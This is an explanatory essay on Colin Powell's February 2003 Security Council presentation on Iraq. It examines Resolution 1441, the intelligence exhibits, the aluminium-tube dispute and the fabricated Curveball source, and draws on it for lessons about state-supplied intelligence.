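# State-supplied intelligence as evidence of treaty violations: the 2003 Iraq presentation and its lessons for AI

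## The presentation of 5 February 2003 and the rules it was judged by

State-supplied intelligence is information that a government's intelligence services gather and the government presents as evidence against another state. It is common in disputes over arms agreements, because states seldom break agreements in public and a rival's spies are often the first to notice. By 2026 American officials were making accusations of this sort about Chinese work on artificial intelligence. The best-known case is from 5 February 2003, when US Secretary of State Colin Powell spent about ninety minutes telling the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. His main claims about those weapons were wrong.

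### What Iraq had to do

As a condition of the ceasefire in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any ballistic missile that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors from a UN commission, UNSCOM, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked Iraq's compliance for most of the 1990s. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before three days of American and British air strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix came to lead. UNMOVIC had no inspectors in Iraq for almost three more years.

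The UN Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq with *Resolution 1441*, which all fifteen members voted for on 8 November 2002. The Council declared Iraq already in "material breach", a term from treaty law for the violation of an essential part of an agreement, and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had thirty days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. It also had to give inspectors immediate access to any site, including presidential palaces, and let them interview scientists in private, outside Iraq if the inspectors preferred. UNMOVIC handled the chemical, biological and missile questions, and the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear ones.

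Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration and a failure to cooperate would amount to a further material breach, even if nobody found a weapon. Iraq could therefore break the resolution by failing to account for weapons that no longer existed, which turned out to be close to its real position. Paragraph 10 asked every state to give the inspectors whatever it knew about prohibited programmes, so the Council had provided a route for secret intelligence through Blix and ElBaradei.

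The members voted unanimously for the resolution but did not agree on what would follow a breach or who would establish the facts. *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), the United Nations' press summary of the vote, reports that France, Russia, China and others welcomed the absence of "automaticity", meaning that a violation would not by itself license the use of force. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed that the resolution held no hidden trigger, but added that if the Council failed to act, nothing in the text would stop a member state from enforcing UN resolutions. China and Russia insisted that only the two inspection bodies could report a violation.

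Inspections resumed on 27 November. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of some 12,000 pages, which Blix said contained little information. On 16 January inspectors found twelve empty chemical warheads. On 27 January Blix told the Council that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament, but neither he nor ElBaradei was ready to draw conclusions about weapons. The next day President George W. Bush called for a meeting at which Powell would present American intelligence.

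### What Powell showed

The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003) preserves the presentation, and the White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003) has the slides in place. Powell gave his exhibits in this order:

1. An intercepted conversation of 26 November 2002, in which an Iraqi colonel asks a general what to say about a "modified vehicle" and assures him that his unit has evacuated everything.
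2. An intercept of 30 January 2003, in which a headquarters officer tells an officer in the field to search scrap areas for forbidden ammunition and then destroy the message.
3. Informants' reports that officials had hidden documents, computer drives and weapons, with a photograph of some 2,000 pages leaving a nuclear scientist's home in UN hands.
4. Satellite photographs of four bunkers at an ammunition depot, Taji, which Powell said had held chemical munitions until Iraq cleaned them out ahead of an inspection.
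5. Satellite photographs of trucks at three weapons-related sites in November 2002, as samples of "housecleaning" at close to thirty.
6. Informants' reports that Iraq had threatened its scientists with death for talking and had issued a false death certificate for one of them.
7. Drawings of biological weapons factories on trucks and rail cars, which Powell attributed to an eyewitness and three supporting sources.
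8. An old video, obtained by UNSCOM, of an Iraqi jet spraying 2,000 litres of simulated anthrax.
9. Satellite photographs of Al-Musayyib, where a human source reported a movement of chemical weapons in May 2002 and where Iraq had stripped off the topsoil by July.
10. Reports of Iraqi purchases of chemicals and equipment that also have civilian uses.
11. An intercept, a few weeks old, in which one officer tells another to remove the expression "nerve agents" from wireless instructions.
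12. Informants' reports that Saddam Hussein had authorised commanders to use chemical weapons and that Iraq had tested agents on prisoners.
13. High-strength aluminium tubes, which most American experts took for parts of uranium centrifuges, and reports of attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines.
14. Reports that Iraq had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, and that two newer missiles, the Al-Samoud 2 and the Al-Fatah, flew beyond 150 kilometres.
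15. A satellite photograph of a new engine test stand, large enough, Powell said, for missiles that could fly 1,200 kilometres.
16. The track of a drone that had flown 500 kilometres in a test, when Iraq had declared a range of 80.
17. A photograph of a camp in north-eastern Iraq and detainees' accounts of ties to al-Qaeda, including one of Iraqi training in chemical or biological weapons.

Powell announced his legal conclusion after the sixth exhibit, before he reached the weapons themselves. He told the Council that Iraq was in further material breach and called this "irrefutable and undeniable". He based this conclusion on Iraq's thin declaration and its concealment. The weapons exhibits, where his evidence failed most badly, addressed a separate question: whether the danger was too great to give the inspectors more time.

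### Informants, intercepts and photographs

Nearly everything on the list came from human sources, intercepted communications or satellite images. Arms controllers call a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection "national technical means" when the state uses them to check whether others are keeping an agreement. Governments guard each kind of intelligence for different reasons. Source protection is the general practice of withholding who or what supplied information so that the source survives and can be used again.

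Human sources are officials, defectors or prisoners who tell an intelligence service what they have seen or heard. They can report what happens under a roof or in a leader's office, which cameras cannot see, but they can also lie. The case for secrecy is stronger for them than for any other kind of source, since exposure may kill them and will discourage the next recruit. Powell told the Council that the engineer who had described the mobile factories was hiding abroad and that Saddam Hussein would kill the man if he found him. Because of the same secrecy, no minister in the chamber could learn that American intelligence officers already had serious doubts about the engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

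Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a claim has independent corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not trace back to the same source. Outsiders who cannot see the sources cannot tell whether four reports come from four people. Insiders can lose track as well. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a US presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, describes how daily reports to the president gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from one source.

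Intercepts have two weaknesses as evidence, although they seem stronger because they record the accused's own words. The listener has to guess at context the speakers share, and playing a recording publicly reveals to the speakers which channel to abandon. Powell's "nerve agents" tape shows both problems. He interpreted the order on it as coming from an officer worried that somebody might be listening. When he added, "Well, somebody was," he revealed to the Iraqi army that the Americans could intercept its radio traffic.

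A satellite photograph is less secret than the capabilities it reveals: how sharp the images are, how often the satellite passes, and which details analysts look for. Charles Duelfer, who led the post-war search for Iraq's weapons, gives an example in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004; DCI stands for Director of Central Intelligence). In 1994 an Iraqi minister asked why Americans always attacked buildings. The Iraqis had grasped that American analysts identified a building, gave it a function and treated the building itself as the capability, so they moved key equipment out and scattered it. Powell's Taji slides gave away similar information. They identified a security post and a decontamination truck as the signs of a chemical bunker, which any government with such bunkers could then remove. The ministers also could not judge the pictures for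 themselves. Powell admitted that satellite images were hard for the average person to interpret, and hard for him, and offered to explain what his specialists saw.

For all three kinds, the details an outsider would need to check the claim would often reveal the source.

### A council without rules of evidence

Powell used courtroom language. He said that Iraq had been "found guilty", that the Council had "convicted" it, and that he was offering "evidence, not conjecture". But the Security Council is a body of governments and, unlike a court, has no rules about hearsay, no standard of proof and no means for the accused to examine the material. Resolution 1441 sends a reported breach to the Council "for assessment" and leaves each member to decide what evidence is enough.

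The meeting's chairman, Germany's foreign minister Joschka Fischer, urged speakers to keep to seven minutes and told members to hold their questions for Blix and ElBaradei until lunch. The ministers then read out statements, and none of them asked Powell about any of his sources.

Britain, Spain and Bulgaria treated the presentation as proof. The other eleven members thanked Powell and wanted the inspections to continue. Many also wanted the inspectors to have the material. China thought they could evaluate it on the spot, and Russia wanted its own experts to study it too. France proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors and setting up a centre to pass them intelligence in real time. Syria hoped that nobody would swamp the inspectors with unreliable information.

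Hardly anyone disputed the substance of the presentation. The French minister, Dominique de Villepin, thought it possible that Iraq held significant stocks of anthrax and botulinum toxin. Fischer said the American findings partly matched what Germany knew, and attributed this to a close exchange of information. Such agreement is weaker support than it seems, because two services that share reports may be relying on the same informant.

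Iraq spoke last. Its ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, complained that he had only a few minutes to answer a ninety-minute presentation. He denied everything, suggested that the tapes were fabrications, and pointed out that inspectors had made 575 visits to 321 sites without confirming the American and British allegations. He was right on the central question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But in the same speech he also denied that Iraq had used chemical weapons against its own people at Halabja in 1988, despite overwhelming evidence, which gave ministers good reason to give his word little weight.

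Because there was no procedure for testing the claims, their credibility depended heavily on Powell's reputation. Angola's minister welcomed the information because it came through Powell's "respected and authoritative voice". Powell also relied on the burden that Resolution 1441 had put on Iraq, arguing that the world had evidence that the old chemical weapons once existed and none from Iraq that they were gone. This was a fair point about Iraq's legal duties but poor evidence of what Iraq still had, because a government that has destroyed its gas and kept no convincing records looks the same on paper as one that has hidden it. The WMD Commission found the same error among American analysts, who came to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons and treated contrary information as a sign of better concealment.

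### The invasion and the search

The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution in late February, declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. They could not get enough votes and abandoned it on 17 March. The inspectors left, and the invasion began on 20 March. Washington and London argued that earlier resolutions already gave them authority to invade. Both governments cited the threat of Iraqi weapons as their main reason, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004).

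The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, then searched the country and questioned its former rulers. It concluded overall, in the part of its report titled *Regime Strategic Intent*, that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once UN sanctions ended, but he had no written plan. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the US intelligence agencies had jointly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, possessed biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical agent. The group found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme, no biological stockpile, no mobile factories, and only a small number of old, abandoned chemical shells.

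Some caution about the searchers' findings is reasonable, because many of the people who talked to them were prisoners facing prosecution. Duelfer himself suggested that "we found no evidence" might sometimes mean "we recognized no evidence". RFE/RL reported that he told the Senate he could not entirely rule out leftover stocks, though he judged that there were none. No later discovery has contradicted that judgment.

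The WMD Commission wrote that missile ranges were "just about the only thing" the agencies got right, but even on missiles their record was mixed. The *Comprehensive Report*'s volume on delivery systems contains no evidence that Iraq kept any Scuds after 1991, and none of Iraq's designs for long-range missiles reached production. But the Al-Samoud 2 did exceed the 150-kilometre limit. The Council needed secret American intelligence less for this claim than for any other, because Iraq had described the missile in its December declaration and the UN convened a panel of outside experts to examine it in February 2003. The UN then banned the missile and ordered its destruction. Iraq began destroying its stock in early March and had not finished when the inspectors were withdrawn.

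## The aluminum tubes

Powell's main nuclear exhibit was an aluminum tube that outsiders could measure. Jordan had seized a shipment in 2001, American and Australian scientists had samples, and IAEA inspectors had seen thousands of similar tubes in Iraq during the 1990s. The tubes were also the core of the American nuclear case. Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets, but in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most US agencies called its pursuit of them "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

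### The order

In 2000 Iraq's military procurement authority set out to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong, hard aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. Each was to be 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. David Albright reconstructed the deal in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003) from interviews with the middlemen. He had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in the 1990s and had publicised the experts' doubts about the tubes before the war, so he was himself involved in the dispute.

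A Baghdad trader passed the order to a firm in Jordan. An Australian company, which said it found the request on an aluminum industry website, gave the work to a Chinese mill. American and Australian intelligence learned of the deal, and in mid-2001 Jordan seized the first container of about 2,000 tubes. The Jordanian firm had told its supplier that the tubes would become flanges and pulleys for cars. National Review quoted an account of the CIA's side that mentions another false story, about race-car parts in Lebanon.

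These lies were a fair reason for suspicion. UN sanctions also barred Iraq from buying such tubes outside UN channels, so the purchase was a violation even if the tubes were for rockets.

### What a rotor needs and what a rocket needs

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed inside a rotor, a closed cylinder that turns in a vacuum. Molecules carrying the heavier uranium-238 concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Each machine does very little enrichment, so a plant pipes thousands of them together.

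Faster rotors separate much better, but the strength of the wall limits their speed. The stress in a thin spinning wall equals the density of the metal times the square of the wall's speed. Thickness does not affect this stress, because a thicker wall has more metal to bear the load but proportionally more metal to hold in. Extra thickness therefore adds weight without allowing a higher speed. Designers make rotor walls about a millimetre thick or less, balance the rotors carefully, and make them wide enough for the gas to circulate.

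A small rocket's casing, by contrast, holds burning propellant, and the load comes from hot gas pushing outwards. The stress equals the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, so a thicker wall does make the casing stronger. The casing also has to slide out of its launcher without sticking. It has to survive years in storage, since a small corrosion pit can burst the motor and kill whoever fires it. For accuracy, the rockets should all weigh nearly the same.

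Albright's comparison, in millimetres, includes these four designs:

| | Tubes Iraq sought, 2000–2002 | Italian Medusa rocket | Early aluminium rotor (Zippe type) | Iraq's carbon-fibre rotor, by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 | 868 | under 400 | 614 |
| Diameter | 81 (outer) | 81 (outer) | 76 (outer) | 146 (inner) |
| Wall | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | 2000- or 7000-series aluminium | carbon fibre |

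The tubes matched the Medusa because Iraq had copied that rocket. It bought more than 100,000 of the air-launched Medusas in 1985 and later developed a ground-launched version, the Nasser 81. It had no design drawings, so its engineers measured the rockets they had. Iraq imported 160,000 tubes for the copies, of the same size and alloy as those it sought in 2000, and declared their use to inspectors in 1996. Most of the tubes corroded in outdoor storage. By the end of 2002 Iraq was making about 10,000 rockets a year and had some 7,000 usable tubes left.

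A rocket factory could have used the new tubes after trimming the ends and cutting threads, but a centrifuge builder would have had to cut each one to less than half its length and shave off most of the wall's thickness.

### The two camps

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center supported them by judging the tubes poor material for rockets. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were much more likely to be for rockets. INR (the State Department's intelligence office) and the IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy.

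The CIA's case relied heavily on an analyst who had worked in the American centrifuge programme before its cancellation in 1985. He compared the tubes with two old families of centrifuge, named after the American Jesse Beams and the Austrian Gernot Zippe. The argument had some basis, because aluminium centrifuges were the only ones Iraq had built without extensive foreign help, and the CIA reasoned that Iraq would build what it could, even if better designs existed. The Energy Department replied that nobody had got the Beams design beyond a pilot plant. Iraq had dropped its own version in 1989, before putting any uranium gas into it, and had moved on to a better machine with help from German engineers.

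Tests at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, showed that the German-assisted prototype could do four to five times the separating work of a machine with an 81 mm aluminium rotor, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. If Iraq had gone back to aluminium, it would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run. Yet the tubes it was trying to buy would have supplied 100,000 to 150,000 machines, enough for eight to ten bombs a year.

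CIA analysts took the size of the order as a sign of a huge enrichment plant. But a plant also needs bearings, outer casings and two end caps for every rotor, and no intelligence service had detected Iraq buying these in large numbers. The order was large for a rocket programme too. By Albright's count, Iraq was seeking 114,000 tubes by 2002, more than eleven years' supply at its rate of rocket production, although it had bought even more for the same rocket in the 1980s.

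The Army's rocket specialists made the clearest error when they judged in September 2002 that tubes of this material and precision were "highly unlikely" to be meant for rocket motors. The commission found that fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had made rockets from the same alloy. The Army centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The Energy Department had published them in an August 2001 report, which the analysts said they had never received.

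The Army centre's opinion made the CIA's analysts, who were not rocket experts, more confident because it looked like independent corroboration from the national authority on conventional weapons. However, one expert told Albright he believed the CIA had not given the centre all the facts. If he was right, the centre's opinion was not fully independent of the CIA's.

The CIA could have settled much of the dispute over the tubes by getting the exact specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket. One of its officers proposed this, but in early September 2002 the agency turned him down, saying it did not need the information because the tubes were for centrifuges. Neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion.

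The argument from price was also weak. The Estimate reported that Iraq had paid up to $17.50 a tube and cited this "high" price as a sign that the purchase had high priority. When the Energy Department asked an American manufacturer for a quote on the same tube without the tight tolerances, the manufacturer quoted $19.27.

The spin tests were more misleading than useful. A CIA contractor reported spinning an 81 mm tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute, a wall speed of about 250 metres a second. The Estimate cited this as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges. In January 2003 the contractors ran faster tests, which seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not distinguished tube failures from equipment failures. The contractors then sent corrected data, from which the CIA concluded that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions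 a minute, or about 380 metres a second. The Energy Department did not accept the correction. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee called the CIA's first reporting of the tests misleading and in some cases incorrect, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004). Even an undisputed result would not have shown that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, because rocket designers also want strong metal.

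The CIA's best evidence was the tolerances, the amounts by which a finished tube may deviate from its stated dimensions. Records that the Iraq Survey Group collected after the war confirm that Iraq had asked for unusually small ones. Iraqi drawings from 1993 allowed the outer diameter to vary by 0.2 mm in either direction. After 2000, it could be up to 0.1 mm below the stated size but not above it. The Italian rocket that Iraq was copying allowed up to 0.4 mm above, so Iraq was demanding more precision than the original required.

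The Energy Department agreed that the specifications seemed excessive for rockets but pointed out that they were also odd for centrifuges. They were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier rotors, and the machining needed to make a rotor would have cut away the precise surfaces Iraq was paying for. The department added that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign design often specify more precision than they need. In 2001, when the CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges, the ones it had were rough inside and made to looser tolerances than later orders.

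### From "could" to "was meant for"

Every agency agreed that Iraq could have turned the tubes into rotors. The CIA told senior officials this, after saying that the agencies disagreed about the most likely use. According to the *Case Study*, the agreement that Iraq could do this led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that the nuclear programme had restarted. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, said on television that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs".

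The tubes were a dual-use item, with both a permitted and a prohibited use, so buying them revealed little about intent by itself. The purchase was evidence of a centrifuge program only to the extent that a centrifuge team would have been more likely to buy the tubes than a rocket team. A team making Nasser 81 rockets would have ordered exactly this tube, while a centrifuge team might conceivably have ordered it if it was willing to abandon its best design, rebuild every piece and accept a poor machine. The analysts who relied on the argument that the tubes "could be used for" centrifuges had not considered how likely a rocket team was to buy them.

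Analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges did see evidence that they were for rockets, but they explained it away. The Army centre called the rocket explanation "a poorly disguised cover story". A CIA memorandum for senior officials suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the disagreement among American agencies. By this reasoning, no evidence about rockets could count against the centrifuge theory, because even a perfect match with a declared rocket or Iraqi documents about rocket design could be part of a clever cover. The commission wrote that in some quarters the theory "literally could not be disproved".

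Governments do use cover stories, and Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so it was worth testing whether the rocket order was one. If Iraq had hidden a centrifuge project inside the order, analysts might have expected it to guard the specifications, buy other centrifuge parts, and ask for tubes that differed from the ones the rockets used. The traders faxed the exact dimensions to foreign companies on papers without security markings, and nobody found the other parts. Only the third sign appeared, in the tubes' tighter tolerances. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991, later told interrogators that rockets would have made a poor disguise because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

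### The surprise of 1991

The analysts had good reason to fear being fooled. In November 1990 the US agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, defectors and inspectors revealed a far larger effort that was pursuing several enrichment methods, and the agencies concluded that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. According to a later review by the National Intelligence Council, which produces the Estimates, analysts worried during 2002 that they might be facing a similar surprise. One person who received classified briefings told Albright that the CIA believed the Energy Department had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and was doing so again.

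Iraq gave the analysts further cause for suspicion. It hid much of its centrifuge work until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the old centrifuge programme, kept some 200 design drawings and several key components hidden until 2003. The commission did not blame the analysts for starting from the suspicion that Iraq was still working on centrifuges, and it found it less clear whether the tubes suited centrifuges than whether they suited rockets.

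The lesson of 1991 was that missing evidence might mean good concealment, but the analysts applied it to evidence they had, such as the dimensions of a rocket that Iraq had openly declared. This is motivated analysis, reading evidence to fit a conclusion already held or wanted. Whether anyone outside the agencies pushed them towards it is disputed. The commission found no political pressure on analysts. Kerr reports that the Senate committee found no attempt to apply any, although three of its Democratic members thought that officials had done so through public statements and repeated requests to revise judgments.

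The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence, yet it joined the majority in judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, and reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to be based on forgeries. The department's analyst later admitted that it had not wanted to say, before the war, that Iraq was not rebuilding. That left INR as the only dissenter on the main judgment, which made the consensus look stronger than the evidence for it.

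### What Powell told the Council

Powell (2003) acknowledged the controversy, telling the ministers that "most U.S. experts" thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" thought they were for rockets. Most agencies did hold the centrifuge view, but many of them had no centrifuge specialists. Albright found that virtually all the centrifuge experts who had evaluated the case, in the United States and abroad, rejected the CIA's view. Powell did not mention the Nasser 81, or that the doubters included the Energy Department and his own department's intelligence office, both of which had commented on drafts of his speech.

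Nine days before the presentation, ElBaradei had told the ministers in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the tubes appeared consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets, and that they would not suit centrifuges without modification. He added that the attempt to buy them was still prohibited.

Powell correctly said that every expert who had examined the tubes thought Iraq could adapt them for centrifuges, and that Iraq had no business buying them. He then argued, "as an old Army trooper", that each batch had a higher specification than the last, and that the latest had very smooth surfaces with an anodised (oxide) coating. He asked why Iraq would go to such trouble over something that, in a rocket, would "soon be blown into shrapnel". But the tube was the rocket's motor, not its warhead, and had to hold together under pressure. Anodising protects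 it from the corrosion that had ruined most of Iraq's earlier stock. Aluminium centrifuge rotors do not need the coating, and turning these tubes into rotors would have removed it.

### What the searches found

ElBaradei returned to the Council on 7 March 2003 with an update to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. His inspectors had reviewed design documents, procurement records and committee minutes, taken samples and interviewed the people involved. A team of centrifuge experts from the United States and three European countries had assessed the tubes. They concluded that the purchases were probably unrelated to centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes in them. Powell, speaking the same day, still maintained that the material and tolerances were at least 50 per cent more exact than rocket casings usually require.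 The Medusa and an American rocket of similar size, the Hydra 70, both used the same alloy as the tubes.

The IAEA depended heavily on papers and witnesses that Iraq supplied, and at least one of the papers, a letter of 6 March, was wrong. In it, Iraq said that rockets made from its old tubes already met the new, tighter specifications, but the Iraq Survey Group later found quality-control records that contradicted this. The inspectors had seen the old tubes themselves, so they did not need Iraq's word for the basic match.

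After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group interviewed the rocket engineers and the former nuclear scientists. It concluded that Iraq's interest in the tubes was "best explained" by the rockets, and it found no sign of a project to design an 81 mm rotor. Obeidi said he would have hesitated "a million times" before rescaling his proven centrifuge. Iraq also had 500 tons of solid 120 mm shafts made of the same aluminum alloy, which it was using for rockets although it could have made wider and better rotors from them.

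Some facts did not fit this explanation well. Iraq had been making rockets with tubes well below the standard it demanded from foreign suppliers. In late 2002 it began making its own tubes to looser specifications, which the engineer in charge said did not affect the rocket's performance. The army approved the looser design in January 2003, but Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company for the high-specification tubes when the war began. In 2004 a foreign intelligence service reported that someone had asked a potential supplier about 84 mm tubes, which would not fit the rocket's launcher. The searchers could not corroborate this or establish a link to Iraq.

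The survey group attributed most of these puzzles to office politics. In 2000 a committee of seventeen was to make the rockets more accurate. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, wanted quick results and frightened his staff, and several witnesses said that members tightened the specifications largely to appear to be doing something. The lead production engineer set one limit twice as strict as the rocket needed, partly because Iraqi managers could go to prison over the cost of rejected parts. No one had permission to loosen the committee's figures. Huwaysh contradicted his colleagues on several points, but their account explains why a rocket programme would have been so wasteful. The centrifuge explanation requires a programme that left no designs, other parts or staff.

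By March 2005 the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

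## The mobile laboratories and the source called Curveball

Powell's main biological exhibit was the germ factories that Iraq had supposedly mounted on trucks and rail cars. Nobody had photographed or captured one, so outsiders could not physically examine them as they could the aluminium tubes. Powell showed drawings based mostly on the invented account of Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer whose real name was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi.

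The WMD Commission's *Case Study* attributes the change in the agencies' view of Iraq's biological weapons mainly to Curveball's reports. In the late 1990s the agencies judged that Iraq could have such weapons. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that it had them, and that most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

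### A source held by another service

Janabi had left Iraq and wanted asylum in Germany. The BND, Germany's Federal Intelligence Service, interviewed him and passed its reports to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the DIA that gathered information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent other American agencies almost 100 reports from him.

In Curveball's account, Iraq began planning seven mobile plants in 1995, six on trailers and one on rail cars, so that it could go on making germ agents while UN inspectors searched its buildings. Stations that cleaned and treated crop seed served as cover. He said that one plant began production in July 1997, and that the crews worked from Thursday night through Friday, the Muslim holy day, when the inspectors stayed away. He also said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve technicians.

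The BND shared the reports but would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. The reports were also translated twice before they reached American analysts. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004, Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, his interviewers' notes were in a third language, and Defense HUMINT officers translated the notes back into English. A CIA analyst told the committee that this had caused some misunderstandings.

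Intelligence services normally check a source in two steps. The officers who collect his information try to establish who he is, whether he could have seen what he describes, and why he is talking. Analysts then ask whether the story is consistent and technically possible. Defense HUMINT was responsible for the first step but did not attempt it. Its officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit" for Curveball's reports, and that if analysts believed the information, the source was validated.

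The analysts assessed whether Curveball's account was technically plausible, and they were impressed. His descriptions were detailed, the equipment could have worked, and the story explained how Iraq might have evaded the inspectors. But a trained engineer can be expected to make an invented factory technically plausible. Checks of his employment and travel might have exposed him, but nobody made them. In February 2003, when a CIA office finally raised the lack of vetting, a Defense HUMINT division chief wrote that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable.

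Meanwhile the agencies' wording grew firmer. In December 2000 they wrote that credible reporting from a single source "suggests" Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators that "we know" Iraq could make them in mobile units.

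### The warnings

The first warning came in May 2000, when a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA met Curveball, the only American intelligence official to do so before the war. The specialist was looking for signs that Curveball had been exposed to a germ agent or vaccinated against one, which would have supported the story of the accident. The result was inconclusive. But Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, contrary to what the Germans had told the Americans. The specialist also thought that the German officer in charge of the case had "fallen in love with his asset" and could not imagine that the story was wrong.

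In early 2001 the CIA received messages saying that the BND considered Curveball "out of control" and could not find him. The CIA's biological weapons analysts saw these messages, but analysts at other agencies did not.

Later in 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al-Nadaf, one of the sites Curveball had named, showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. This warning deserved more weight than the earlier ones about his drinking and disappearances, because it bore directly on whether his story was true and analysts could examine the wall without access to him. Analysts "set that information aside" because it did not fit the rest of his account, and they speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.

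In April 2002 another foreign service that was receiving Curveball's reports told the CIA it had doubts. It was inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail. But it had noticed inconsistencies, and some of his behaviour seemed typical of people it would normally judge to be fabricators. The service officially continued to support his reports.

The Germans too were more doubtful in private than in public. In the autumn of 2002 the chief of the CIA division that dealt with the BND asked a BND representative over lunch for a meeting with Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that the BND would deny all this if asked, to avoid embarrassment. On 20 December the BND again refused access but agreed to let the United States use the information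 publicly if it protected the source. The head of the BND had also written to Tenet. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2006) quotes a CIA cable that gives the letter's main point, that experts from several services had found the information plausible but could not verify it. Tenet testified that he never saw the letter or the cable, and nobody passed the doubts on to Powell.

### The other three sources

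The Estimate attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", and Powell told the Council about an eyewitness and three others. The four sources differed greatly in how much they had contributed, and they had not all described the same thing.

| Source | Reports on mobile units | What he described | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | Seven plants producing germ agents | The CIA and Defense HUMINT withdrew every report in 2004 |
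| Iraqi civil engineer seeking asylum | One, June 2001 | Germ production in trailers at an arms site | He contradicted it in October 2003, but nobody withdrew the report |
| Defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress | One, March 2002 | Mobile laboratories for research | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts used the report again from July |
| A fourth man, not publicly identified | One | Fermentation units on trucks and rail cars | The Iraq Survey Group could not corroborate it |

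Only the civil engineer supported Curveball's central claim that Iraq was making germ agents on trailers. The American specialist who had met Curveball read a draft of Powell's speech the day before the presentation and was surprised that it cited the engineer. He wrote, "we sure didn't give much credence to this report when it came out." When satellite images showed no mobile plant at the site the engineer had named, analysts assumed Iraq was hiding it.

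The fourth man had described equipment for making single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes, and had conceded that it could also produce germ agents. Analysts had some reason to take this seriously, because Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ factory before 1991, had later used a protein project as its cover. But on its own his report was evidence only of mobile dual-use equipment, and analysts had to read it alongside Curveball's to treat it as evidence of a weapon.

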